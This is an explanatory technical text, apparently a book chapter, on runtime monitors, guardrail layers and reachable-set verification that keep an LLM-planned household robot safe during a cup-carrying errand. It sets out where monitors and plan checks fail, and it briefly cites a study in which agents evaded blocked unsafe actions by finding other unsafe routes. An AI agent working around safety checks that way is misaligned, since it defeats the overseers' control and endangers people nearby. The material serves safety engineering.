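A builder could have the robot refuse to act on any reading older than a set limit. *PIER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a limit can and can't do. PIER is a program that approves or refuses a robot's next action based on three scores: how confident the vision system is, how likely the robot is to be touching the object, and how likely the object is to be slipping. If a score fails, PIER can request one more observation at that stage of the task before it refuses.

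The test used invented scores and no robot. For each of five conditions, Li and colleagues generated 120 cases in which the action was safe to approve and 120 in which it was unsafe because contact was missing or the object was slipping. Each cell below gives the number of unsafe cases PIER approved, followed by the number of safe cases it refused.

| Readings | One look | Up to two looks | Up to two looks and a 100 ms age limit |
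|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy | 5 / 57 | 7 / 18 | 7 / 18 |
| Touch readings sometimes missing | 0 / 42 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 18 |
| Reassuring but 500 ms old | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 | 0 / 120 |
| Fresh but falsely reassuring | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 |

The age limit blocked all 120 unsafe cases with old readings, but it also refused all 120 safe ones. Every reading, including the second look, was 500 milliseconds old and therefore over the limit. The 120 cases in each group had identical scores, so they amount to one demonstration of the logic and don't show how often real sensors produce old readings.

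An age limit therefore works only if the robot can get a reading that meets it. MAESTRO took an average of 4.4 seconds to outline the objects in an image, so with a 100-millisecond limit it would never act on the result. The limit has to be longer than the robot's normal delay and shorter than the time in which a change could become dangerous. If no such value exists, the robot needs a faster sensor or a slower, more cautious action. The right limit also depends on which fact the robot is checking. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in 500 milliseconds, which matters at the corridor entrance, but a table rarely fills up in that time.

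The software has to compare each reading's timestamp with the current time. PIER's normal logging checks only that each record is later than the one before, so a series of old readings can pass. If a decision combines a camera image with a touch reading, the builder should apply the age limit to each of them, because the image may be old even when the touch reading is recent.

Limiting the age of readings does not help when a new reading is wrong. PIER approved all 120 unsafe cases in which the scores were fresh but false. Li and colleagues describe a small pilot in which an object detector gave confidence scores of at least 92.6% for three badly obstructed views, and a rule based on its output wrongly approved all three. They could not recover the full settings or raw data, so the pilot only illustrates the problem.

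### The effect of a second look

With noisy readings, the second look reduced the number of safe cases PIER refused from 57 to 18. It also raised the number of unsafe cases it approved from 5 to 7, because an unsafe action that failed the first time could pass the second time.

If errors in different looks are independent, and q is the probability that one look wrongly approves an unsafe action, the probability of a wrongful approval within n looks is

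P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

PIER's first look approved 5 of 120 unsafe cases, or about 4.2%. At that rate, ten independent looks at an unsafe case would have about a 35% chance of approving it at least once. A robot that keeps looking until the check passes will eventually approve many things it should refuse, so a builder needs to limit the number of attempts, as PIER does. A builder could also require two passes in a row, which reduces wrongful approvals but causes more false stops.

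In practice, errors often repeat from one look to the next, and when they do, extra looks neither help nor hurt much. The five questions in VAP-TAMP have a similar weakness, because an error caused by the image can affect all five answers. Moving the camera is more likely to provide new evidence.

### Where to put the checks in the cup errand

With the timings from the errand, the checks could go here:

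| Moment | Facts to test | Response if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before setting off, at second 0 | Way to counter is clear | Wait or take another route |
| Immediately before the grasp, at second 15 | This cup is on counter; gripper is empty | Look for the cup or ask the person |
| Just after the grasp | Robot is holding cup | Try the grasp again |
| At the corridor entrance, at second 30 | Corridor is passable; no person is in corridor | Wait outside |
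| Immediately before putting the cup down, by second 60 | Table has free space; robot is holding cup | Keep hold of the cup and ask |

In the original plan, "go to table" is a single step that starts at the counter, so the check at the corridor entrance falls partway through it. A robot that re-checked only before each step would look at the corridor at about second 15 and enter it 15 seconds later. If somebody enters the corridor every 5 minutes on average, there is a 5% chance that somebody will do so in those 15 seconds. The builder should therefore divide the step in two, so that the robot goes to the entrance, checks the corridor and then crosses it.

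By the same reasoning, the robot should take its last look at the cup immediately before grasping it. Suppose the robot reaches the counter at second 11, looks at the cup, and then takes 4 seconds to plan its arm motion and reach out. If somebody replaces the cup with a different-looking one at second 13, the robot will pick up the wrong cup. Another image at second 14.5, with the gripper open beside the cup, would reveal the swap and leave only half a second in which a later swap could go unnoticed. The grip then secures the cup, so this look covers almost the whole period in which a swap is possible. It is also the robot's last chance to stop before it is holding a full cup.

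A wrist camera may have a poor view at such close range, and a vision-language model may be too slow to use at that point. The robot can run the model when it arrives at the counter, then use a simpler program to compare the final image with the one it has just approved. This comparison will detect if the cup has moved or changed colour, but not if it has been swapped for an identical one.

Every check also lengthens the errand. If the five checks took 4.5 seconds each, the errand would last about 82 seconds instead of 60, and the chance of somebody entering the corridor during it would rise from 18% to 24%. A check that slow would be especially unsuitable at the corridor entrance, because a person can walk about 7 m in 4.5 seconds, so a dedicated person detector is a better choice there. The gripper's sensor can confirm the grasp without querying a model.

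### Changes during a single action

Even a perfect check is accurate only for the moment it is made. *ProAct-VLM* (Ahmed, Moured and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to place a cup on a stand. If somebody takes the stand away after the action begins, the robot may still release the cup at the planned position. Ahmed and colleagues point out that checks before and after actions miss changes like this, and that a single action by a robot arm usually lasts several seconds.

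In the cup errand, the robot goes longest without a check in the corridor. Suppose it finds the corridor empty at second 30 and takes 20 seconds to cross. There is a 6% chance that somebody enters while it crosses, and the next check listed comes only when the robot reaches the person at the table. The builder could divide the crossing into four 5-second parts, with a check before each.

Checks 5 seconds apart are still too infrequent to protect someone walking towards the robot. Shorter parts would help, but a robot that stopped to look every half second would take far longer to cross, giving people more time to walk in. To protect someone who enters after the crossing has begun, the robot has to keep checking the corridor while it moves.

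## Monitoring continuously while the robot acts

A runtime monitor keeps testing its conditions while the robot crosses the corridor, often many times a second. It can catch changes that happen between re-checks, but only if the sensors can detect what its conditions refer to and the robot still has time to react.

### Turning a rule into a running verdict

A plan checker can decide whether a plan obeys a temporal-logic rule because it has the complete sequence of predicted states. A monitor has only the states up to the present, so it needs three verdicts instead of two. The verdict is "violated" if no later event could make the run obey the rule, "satisfied" if no later event could make the run break it, and "undecided" otherwise.

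The rule "never move in the corridor while a person is there" forbids only movement, so a robot already in the corridor when a child arrives can obey by stopping. The formula for this rule is G ¬(m ∧ p), where m means "the robot is moving in the corridor" and p means "a person is in the corridor". The verdict on this formula can become "violated" but never "satisfied", because the robot could always break the rule later. If the rule applies only until the cup is on the table, the verdict can become "satisfied" once the cup is there.

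Monitoring software can convert the rule into an automaton like RoboGuard's, but this automaton reads observations as they arrive instead of the actions in a plan. Each observation moves the automaton to a state, and each state has a verdict. The software stores only the current state, so each update takes the same small amount of computation however long the robot has been running.

If a child steps in while the robot is moving, m and p are both true at that instant, so the strict rule's verdict becomes violated and stays that way, even if the robot brakes perfectly. A more useful rule allows time to stop by requiring m to become false within half a second whenever m and p are both true. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses rules of this form for traffic laws, such as setting off within 10 seconds of a green light when the way is clear. Its automaton starts idle and begins a countdown when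 the trigger occurs. It returns to idle if the required response comes in time and otherwise enters a violated state permanently.

The table shows how the rule with the half-second allowance works when a child passes through the corridor twice. The robot reaches the entrance at second 30 and needs 20 seconds of driving to cross it.

| Second | What happens | Verdict | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
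| 0 | The errand starts with the corridor empty | Undecided | Continues |
| 20 | The child enters while the robot is elsewhere | Undecided | Continues |
| 30 | The robot reaches the entrance with the child still inside | Undecided | Waits, because its next command would take it in |
| 33 | The child leaves | Undecided | Starts to cross |
| 41 | The child comes back in | Undecided, with the countdown running | Brakes |
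| 41.4 | The robot is stationary | Undecided | Stays where it is |
| 46 | The child leaves again | Undecided | Drives on |
| 58 | The robot leaves the corridor | Undecided | Drives to the table |
| 68 | The cup is on the table | Satisfied | Ends the errand |

At second 30, the monitor has to test the command before the motors carry it out. If it checked only the robot's position, it would react only after the robot was inside with the child.

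The verdict is undecided for the first 68 seconds, including second 40, when the child is about to step through the door. An undecided verdict therefore does not mean the robot is out of danger. The builder must also decide what happens when a reading is missing. If the person detector crashes at second 35 and the software keeps using its last result, p stays false and the robot drives on past the child.

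### Why the swapped cup triggers nothing

The cup of cleaning fluid satisfies every condition on the plan's list, so a monitor that tests only those conditions gives the same results as it would for water. Testing more often or applying a more sophisticated rule to the same facts would not change this.

To detect the swap, the monitor needs a condition that refers to the cup's contents and a reading that differs between the two cups. A chemical sensor could test "this cup contains water" directly. An easier condition to test is "this cup has stayed in view since the person filled it", which a fixed camera in the kitchen could check. When someone takes the cup away at second 10, this condition fails, even though the replacement looks the same. The robot still cannot tell what the new cup contains, but it can ask before serving it.

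This condition causes false stops whenever somebody stands between the camera and the counter. It also fails to stop the robot when somebody pours cleaning fluid into the original cup in full view, unless the software can recognise pouring.

### Reacting before the harm

A monitor prevents harm only if

T_sample + T_detect + T_decide + T_stop < T_harm.

T_sample is the full interval between readings, which covers the worst case. T_detect is the time the software needs to recognise the problem, T_decide is the time it needs to choose a response, and T_stop is the time needed to carry it out. T_harm runs from the moment the danger appears to the moment it hurts somebody.

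Suppose a child steps into the corridor 2 m ahead of the robot, and they approach each other, the child walking at 1.6 m/s and the robot driving at 0.5 m/s. Without braking, they would meet after about 0.95 seconds. The table compares a distance sensor with a vision-language model that examines an image every 0.2 seconds and needs two bad answers in a row. The times are illustrative.

| Part of the sum | Distance sensor | Vision-language model |
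|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.05 s | 0.4 s |
| Detection | 0.05 s | 0.25 s |
| Decision | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| Stopping | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Total | 0.41 s | 0.96 s |

The distance sensor leaves half a second to spare, but the vision-language model is just too late. The child could still walk into a robot that stopped in time, so safety engineers require a separation distance.

The robot should brake before it replans, because a language model can take many seconds to produce a new plan.

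The monitor has much more time to detect cleaning fluid, because the fluid harms nobody until somebody drinks it, after second 60. A model that takes several seconds to judge the cup would be fast enough.

### A fast layer and a slow layer

Separate checks may suit these two hazards. A program that compares distances and speeds can prevent a collision without recognising what the robot is carrying or why. Judging whether a drink is safe requires some understanding of the scene, and there is usually time for it.

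The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same division by considering what each part fails to do. A filter on physical motion cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular context, and a system that reasons about meaning lacks the real-time control to prevent a collision. The paper proposes two gates outside the model that plans the robot's actions, so that the model cannot bypass them. A decision gate screens plans and sends rejected ones back for replanning, and an action gate filters the commands that go to the motors. The paper argues for this design but does not report an experiment on the complete system.

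Some hazards develop quickly and also depend on what an object is, such as a child reaching for a knife in the robot's gripper. The fast layer does not recognise the knife, and the slow layer would detect the reaching hand too late. But the slow layer can raise the minimum distance from people when the robot picks up the knife, and the fast layer can then enforce the new distance at its own speed. A cautious builder would let the slow layer increase the distance immediately but require fresh evidence before reducing it, so that the robot would keep the larger distance if the slow layer stopped responding.

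### How the fast layer limits speed

For the quickest control loops, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, recommend leaving safety to the robot's controller, using mechanisms such as control barrier functions or hardware interlocks. A control barrier function h measures the safety margin. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The controller accepts only commands that satisfy

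dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant that the builder chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. If the condition always holds and the margin starts at h(0), the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never falls below zero.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 m from a person. Then h is the distance to the person minus 1 m. With α set to 1 per second, the robot's speed limits are as follows:

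| Distance | Margin h | Speed limit towards a person standing still | Speed limit towards a person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 2.6 m | 1.6 m | 1.6 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | Must retreat at 1.1 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | Must retreat at 1.4 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | Must retreat at 1.6 m/s |

When a planned command breaks the condition, the controller normally substitutes the closest command that satisfies it. A robot driving at 0.5 m/s towards someone standing still would therefore continue as planned until it was 1.5 m away and then slow down gradually. A rule that stopped the robot within 3 m of anyone would cause many more false stops.

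The builder has to choose α to suit the brakes. As the robot slows along the limit, it decelerates at α times its speed. If it can brake from 0.5 m/s to a stop in 0.3 seconds, it can decelerate at about 1.7 m/s². With α at 1, it needs at most 0.5 m/s², well within that capacity. With α at 4, it would start braking later and need 2 m/s², which is more than the brakes can provide.

The last column of the table is more worrying. A small robot with a wall behind it cannot retreat at 1.4 m/s, so no available command satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also fails if a child comes round a corner only 0.8 m away, because the margin is negative from the start.

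Old readings weaken the guarantee too. If the distance reading is 0.2 seconds old and the gap is closing at 2.1 m/s, the true distance may be 0.42 m smaller than the reading, so the builder should subtract this amount from h.

### DoReMi

*DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early system for the slow layer. A language model chooses the robot's next skill and writes the constraints that should hold while the robot carries it out. For example, it adds the constraint "robot holds box" after "pick up box" and removes that constraint after "place box on table". The list of constraints therefore changes as the plan progresses, like the list of assumptions for the cup errand.

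Every 0.2 seconds while the robot moves, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each constraint, such as "Is the robot holding the box?" If two images in a row indicate that the same constraint has failed, the robot abandons the current skill. The software adds the failure to the language model's prompt, and the language model chooses a new step.

Guo and colleagues compared this with two earlier methods on a simulated humanoid. The table gives the share of successful runs.

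| Task | SayCan: no checks | Inner Monologue: a check after each skill | DoReMi: a check every 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a box that never slips | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Carrying a box with a 4% chance of dropping it each second | 43% | 82% | 88% |
| Walking through the densest obstacles | 40% | 40% | 90% |

Continuous checking mattered most on the obstacle course, where checking after each skill was no better than not checking at all. If the robot walks into an obstacle partway through a skill, a check at the end comes too late. A robot that drops a box can still go back for it, but noticing the drop early reduced the average run from 57.2 to 43.2 seconds.

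Guo and colleagues also derive the benefit mathematically. If obstacles appear at random at a rate of λ per second and a skill takes t seconds, a robot that checks only at the end fails with probability 1 − e^(−λt), the same formula used earlier for people entering the corridor. In their analysis, DoReMi reduces this probability to zero, but only if detection and replanning are perfect. They report that the real detector needs several images to be accurate and that a detector based only on vision can fail because of occlusion, viewpoint or misdetection. In the errand, a child behind the robot would be out of sight of its forward-facing camera.

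Waiting for a second image reduces false alarms but adds 0.2 seconds, which the robot in the timing example could not spare. A builder could instead have the robot slow down after the first bad answer and stop after the second.

### AgentSpec and ProbGuard

AgentSpec, a rule language for language-model agents, replaces the changing list of questions with fixed rules. Each rule contains a trigger, conditions to test and a response. For the corridor, any command to drive could trigger a rule that blocks the command if the route passes through the corridor while a person is there. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it stopped the robot. But Wang and Wei point out that AgentSpec detects a violation only when one is imminent or has already happened. It also relies on people to write rules for each task.

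Their own system, ProbGuard, tries to intervene earlier. Before deployment, it records runs of the robot or agent and reduces every moment to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state, and ProbGuard counts how often each state follows another. In one example, the stove came on in 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "stove off, agent in kitchen", so ProbGuard gives that change a probability of 16.85%.

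These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. It intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ, so a higher threshold makes the monitor stricter. For example, with a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard issues a warning if the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on and the probability of staying safe is 0.86.

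Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In some tests ProbGuard stopped the agent, and in others it added a warning to the agent's prompt and let it continue.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
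| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold almost eliminated unsafe behaviour, but task completion fell by 49 percentage points, which suggests that most of the interventions in otherwise successful tasks were false stops. Warnings preserved most of the completed tasks but left about one run in seven unsafe, because the agent could still respond badly. A warning in a prompt is too weak for a hazard such as a child in the corridor.

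Calculating the probability from scratch took about 430 milliseconds per decision. When ProbGuard calculated the results for every state beforehand and looked them up, the overhead fell to 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models and stayed below 50 milliseconds for models with 32 states. Converting the simulator's observations into true-or-false facts took 0.07 milliseconds, but a physical robot would have to get those facts from camera images, which can take far longer than the lookup.

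In a driving simulation, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe runs at a threshold of 0.3, and it warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. In three of the seven scenarios, the warning came less than a second ahead. The longest lead time, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised a false alarm on every safe run.

Prediction could still help in the cup errand. A 20-second crossing has about a 94% chance of staying clear, so a threshold of 90% would let the robot start. Suppose that in the recorded runs, six out of ten children who walked towards the corridor went in. When a child starts walking that way, the chance of staying clear drops to 40%, so the robot can begin waiting before she reaches the door.

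The recorded runs limit how accurate the forecast can be. Wang and Wei used 30 runs per task, although they calculate that a formal guarantee for the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000. Even that guarantee would not cover a badly chosen set of facts. If "child walking towards corridor" isn't one of them, the chain represents the child's approach as the same state as any other moment with an empty corridor.

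### Runtime governance

Qin and colleagues include monitoring in a runtime governance layer between the agent and the robot. The layer decides whether a skill is available, checks each request against rules, monitors the robot while it acts and manages recovery afterwards. It also lets people intervene and records every decision. Because the layer is separate from the agent, an operator can change the rules without changing the planning model.

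Qin and colleagues tested the full layer on a simulated arm on a mobile base. They compared it with two systems that check requests only beforehand, one modelled on RoboGuard and the other on AutoRT, which screens proposed tasks against a written "robot constitution". All three intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised requests. The researchers then introduced problems after approval, such as excessive force or a person coming close. The full layer detected 61.3% of these and the other two detected none. With the full layer, the share of problems after which the robot continued unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%.

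These figures are weaker evidence about real monitors than they appear. The two earlier designs scored zero because the researchers' versions had no monitoring during execution, although the original RoboGuard receives map updates and regenerates its rules. For the full layer, the researchers set the chance of detecting a problem to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the simulated environment. These settings average 0.6, so a detection rate of about 61% follows from them and does not measure the performance of any sensor or detector.

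The layer detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it responded to people only under its settings for shared spaces. In a home, it should always respond to people, since anyone may walk in.

Qin and colleagues also calculate how further tests help when a monitor misses a problem at first, using the same formula as for repeated looks before an action. If each test has an independent 60% chance of detecting the problem, three tests detect it about 94% of the time. At 0.2 seconds per test, the two extra tests add 0.4 seconds.

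### What to specify for each condition

A rule such as "no person in the corridor" leaves most of a monitor's behaviour open. The builder also has to say where the reading comes from, how old it may be and what the robot does when it is missing. For the errand, two conditions could look like this:

| Item | No person is in the corridor while the robot moves there | The filled cup has stayed in view |
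|---|---|---|
| Source of the reading | Distance sensors and a person detector covering the whole corridor | A fixed camera above the counter |
| When it applies | From the entrance until the robot leaves | From second 0 until the grasp at second 15 |
| Maximum observation age | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Evidence that triggers a response | One positive reading | Two views in a row without the cup |
| Meaning of a missing reading | Treat the corridor as occupied | Treat the cup as swapped |
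| Time allowed for the response | 0.5 s to reach a standstill | Any time before somebody drinks |
| Response | Brake and wait | Ask the person or fill another cup |
| Evidence needed to continue | Two seconds of clear readings | Confirmation from the person |

The values are examples, but the rule is deliberately stricter for restarting than for stopping. One positive reading is enough to make the robot brake for a child, while it needs a series of clear readings before it moves again. This prevents it from lurching forward each time the detector briefly loses the child. It also makes it easier for someone to keep the robot from working by triggering false alarms, so the builder should record how often each condition stops the robot and why.

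### Monitoring or verifying in advance

Because a plan check goes out of date so quickly, one could argue for dropping it and relying on monitors. A monitor can react to a child in the corridor even if nobody considered that possibility when writing the plan. It also works when the robot plans as it goes and there is no complete sequence of steps to check beforehand.

A monitor checks the present moment, but some plans are bad well before anything visibly goes wrong. Suppose the world model records that the cup contains cleaning fluid. A plan checker can reject the errand at second 0, before the robot moves, while a monitor with a rule against serving cleaning fluid might react only when the robot reached the table. Or suppose the corridor is too narrow for the robot to let anyone pass. Each metre of the crossing may be safe on its own, but if a person comes the other way when the robot is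 halfway through, the robot has no good option. Finding this kind of problem requires checking the whole plan.

Blocking individual unsafe actions may not produce a safe result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) cites a study of agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. Even when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. A household robot has fewer alternatives than a software agent, but the result is a good reason to send every revised plan back through the plan checker.

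Verifying a plan more thoroughly in advance does not remove the need for monitoring. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to establish that robots are dependable, warns that old state estimates or communication delays can invalidate the assumptions on which the robot acts. A verifier could instead assume that a person may enter the corridor at any moment. It would then have to prove that the robot can respond safely from every point in the corridor, and the robot would still need a sensor to detect the person. If the robot has no safe response, the verifier must reject every plan that uses the corridor, even when nobody is home.

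Neither method can therefore replace the other, but they complement each other. The plan check proves that the errand is safe as long as certain facts hold, and the monitor tests those facts while the robot acts. The plan check gives the builder more reason to think that the monitor is testing the right facts, while only the monitor can reveal that one of them has changed.

Combining the plan checker with the monitor does not help if a fact changes faster than the robot can respond or if no sensor can test it, as with the contents of the cup. If both rely on the same person detector, both will miss any child it misses. Both also depend on the rule being right. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models preserved the intended meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language.

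Research has not yet produced a system that removes the need to choose between checking a plan in advance and checking it during execution. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of safety for language-model agents, 15 of which check before execution and eight during it. Advance checks need the complete plan, and most of those 15 studies require a finite workflow defined beforehand. Runtime checks can handle plans the agent generates as it acts, but they cannot verify actions it has not yet generated, and their guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. No approach was at once sound, complete, scalable, accurate about meaning and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

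The review gives a reasonable but incomplete picture of the field. One person did the original screening, and a later repeat of the search found ten earlier studies that the original had missed and that all three reviewers judged eligible. RoboGuard and DoReMi are not among the 38 studies either. The review calls runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, but the household result it quotes, ProbGuard's 65.37% reduction in unsafe behaviour, comes from simulation.

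Whether a builder can rely on monitoring depends on how quickly each hazard can cause harm and whether a sensor can detect it. Monitoring can deal with a child who comes into view 5 m away, but if a child could step out of a doorway half a metre ahead, the plan has to account for that before the robot moves, for example by taking another route or driving slowly past the door. Advance verification also has to cover the robot's response to a hazard, because stopping is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone.

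## Keeping a verified way to stop

When a monitor detects a child in the corridor, the robot needs a response that is still safe at that moment. If its software only starts looking for one then, it loses time and may find nothing. Researchers working with robot arms avoid this by checking a complete stop before every small movement, so that the robot always has one ready.

### Testing against every movement a person could make

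A plan check that uses a snapshot assumes that people stay where they were. The alternative is to assume only that nobody can move faster than some limit, and to work out everywhere a person could be. If a sensor locates a point on someone's body to within a distance δ, and that point never moves faster than v, then t seconds later it lies within

r(t) = δ + v × t

of the measured position. The software does this for each part of the body and adds the thickness of the limb. The result is called a reachable set: all the space the person could occupy by that time. A movement passes if the robot stays out of this space until it has come to rest.

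This accounts for the gap by including the age of the reading in t, so the verdict holds whether the child stands still, turns back or walks straight at the robot.

The drawback is that the space a person could occupy grows very fast, because nobody knows how the person will choose to move, as Pereira and Althoff point out in *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance*. At 1.6 m/s, a person could be anywhere within 96 m by the end of a 60-second errand. That covers the whole home, so no errand would pass the test. The test is useful only over a fraction of a second, and the motion it checks has to end with the robot in a state where it can safely remain.

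### Why a tested stop always remains

The software repeats four steps many times a second:

1. It takes the next short movement that the planner wants and adds a full braking manoeuvre to the end.
2. It computes the space the robot will sweep through and the space people could reach, up to the moment the robot stands still.
3. If the two never overlap, the robot makes the movement and keeps the braking manoeuvre in reserve.
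4. If they could overlap, the robot rejects the movement and carries out the braking manoeuvre it kept from the previous round.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose it begins a round with a tested stop. If the next movement passes its check, the robot completes it and has a newly tested stop available. If the movement fails its check, the robot uses the stop it already has. Either way, it begins the next round stationary or with a tested stop, so the software never has to work out a new stop in an emergency.

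While the robot brakes, the software keeps testing new movements, and the robot resumes its course as soon as one passes.

"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. The robot will be stationary before anyone can touch it, but a person can still walk into it.

### The corridor in numbers

Suppose the robot drives along the corridor at 0.5 m/s in steps of 0.1 seconds, and can brake to a stop in 0.3 seconds. It covers 0.05 m in a step and 0.075 m while braking. The software tests each step while the robot is making the previous one, so the reading is 0.1 seconds old when the step begins. The robot would therefore come to a standstill 0.5 seconds after the reading. If the child moves at up to 1.6 m/s and the measurement error is up to 0.05 m, the nearest part of the child's body could by then be 0.85 m closer than measured.

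In the table, the child walks towards the robot at the full 1.6 m/s. All positions are distances from where the front of the robot starts.

| Step begins | Child's measured position | Closest she could be at standstill | Where the robot would stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.50 m | 0.65 m | 0.125 m | Pass |
| 0.1 s | 1.34 m | 0.49 m | 0.175 m | Pass |
| 0.2 s | 1.18 m | 0.33 m | 0.225 m | Pass |
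| 0.3 s | 1.02 m | 0.17 m | 0.275 m | Fail |

At 0.3 seconds, the robot rejects the fourth step and carries out the stop it tested with the third step. It comes to rest at 0.225 m, 0.6 seconds after the start, when the child is at 0.38 m. If she keeps walking, she bumps into the stationary robot a tenth of a second later.

The guarantee depends on the speed limit. If she had started running at 3 m/s just after the reading of 1.18 m, she would have reached the robot while it was still moving at about 0.3 m/s. The guarantee also depends on the brakes, which may take longer than 0.3 seconds on a wet floor.

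A doorway causes a different problem, because the software cannot compute a reachable set for someone it has not detected. *SaRA* (Schepp, Thumm and colleagues) mentions earlier work on mobile robots and vehicles that handled hidden areas by assuming that an unseen person is about to come out at full speed. Under that assumption, the robot in the example could not drive at 0.5 m/s within about 1 m of an open doorway. Slowing down would not help enough, because the reading and the step alone take 0.2 seconds, in which a person covers 0.32 m. In a narrow corridor, the robot could never pass the door. A builder would have to add a camera that covers the room, or allow contact at a speed too low to hurt anyone.

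### Robot arms that use this test

In 2019, Althoff, Giusti and colleagues applied the idea to arms that users assemble from modules (*Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification*). In their user study, the arm spent 36% less time idle than under the safety standards of the day.

SaRA, which Schepp and colleagues released in 2022, is a software tool that computes reachable sets. It encloses each body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly test whether two capsules overlap. It can use three limits: how fast a body part moves, how hard it can accelerate, and how far an outstretched arm or leg extends. Each limit gives a space certain to contain the person, so the movement is safe if the robot avoids at least one of these spaces.

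In the tests, a physical arm took 0.187 seconds to brake on average and 0.528 seconds at most, plus a delay of 0.01 seconds. SaRA allows for hand speeds of up to 2.0 m/s. With its other settings, the ball around the hand has a radius of about 0.6 m for the average stop and 1.3 m for the longest. Shorter braking times therefore let people work much closer to the arm.

Computing the sets and checking them against the arm took 22 microseconds on average and 98 at most, while the robot's controller typically has between 500 and 4,000 microseconds per cycle. People approached the arm slowly, punched towards it, aimed a headbutt at it and moved a box beside it, and SaRA stopped the arm before every possible collision. However, the participants wore motion-capture markers, and Schepp and colleagues left the handling of hidden body parts to future work.

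### The cost in lost work

An arm that stops whenever somebody might reach it may get little done. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) measured this in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in an arm's workspace. They then simulated how much of its own routine the arm would have completed under different safety methods.

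| Method | Share of the routine completed | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 0.12 ms |
| Stop only when the reachable spaces could overlap | 59.2% | 0.15 ms |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 0.41 ms |

When the system tested reachable spaces, the arm kept much of the work it would lose with a fixed stopping zone, but it still lost about 41% of its routine. With SARA shield, a later system built on the same test, it lost about 7%. When a physical arm worked beside a person, it completed 55.9% of the routine with the test that stops the arm and 93.7% with SARA shield.

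SARA shield lets the robot get more done because it allows contact. If a person could reach the arm, the arm slows until a collision would carry too little energy to injure the body part it hits. The energy limit is much lower if the arm could trap the person against something. For a hand and a robot part with an edge, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand is free to move away and 0.02 joules if it could be trapped. For a moving part with an effective mass of 4.3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 m/s. The software therefore uses the reachable sets to check whether trapping is possible and applies the stricter limit only then.

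Liu and Althoff proposed a related planner in 2021 that checks contact forces. According to Thumm and colleagues, it covers only contact with the end of the arm and needs measurements of human contact for each new robot.

SARA shield's proof assumes that the sensors measure people's pose within a known error, that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, and that people do not actively move into painful contact, since a low limit on the arm's energy does not protect someone who punches it. The fixed 0.25 m/s limit has no comparable proof, because even a light robot moving at that speed can injure someone with a sharp part.

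### Learned controllers

The test can check movements regardless of how the robot selects them, including those produced by a neural network. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied it to a network that learned to control a simulated arm by trial and error. The network output a new target five times a second, while the safety test ran 250 times a second and took about 0.5 milliseconds each time.

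Without the test, the arm had a dangerous collision with a simulated person in about 20% of attempts. With the test, it had none and reached its goal in roughly 65% of attempts, about as often as without it. In another 10%, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm. The remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was standing in the way of the goal.

In a harder task, the shortest path always led through the person. Only the protected network learned to go around the person, because collisions no longer cut its practice short.

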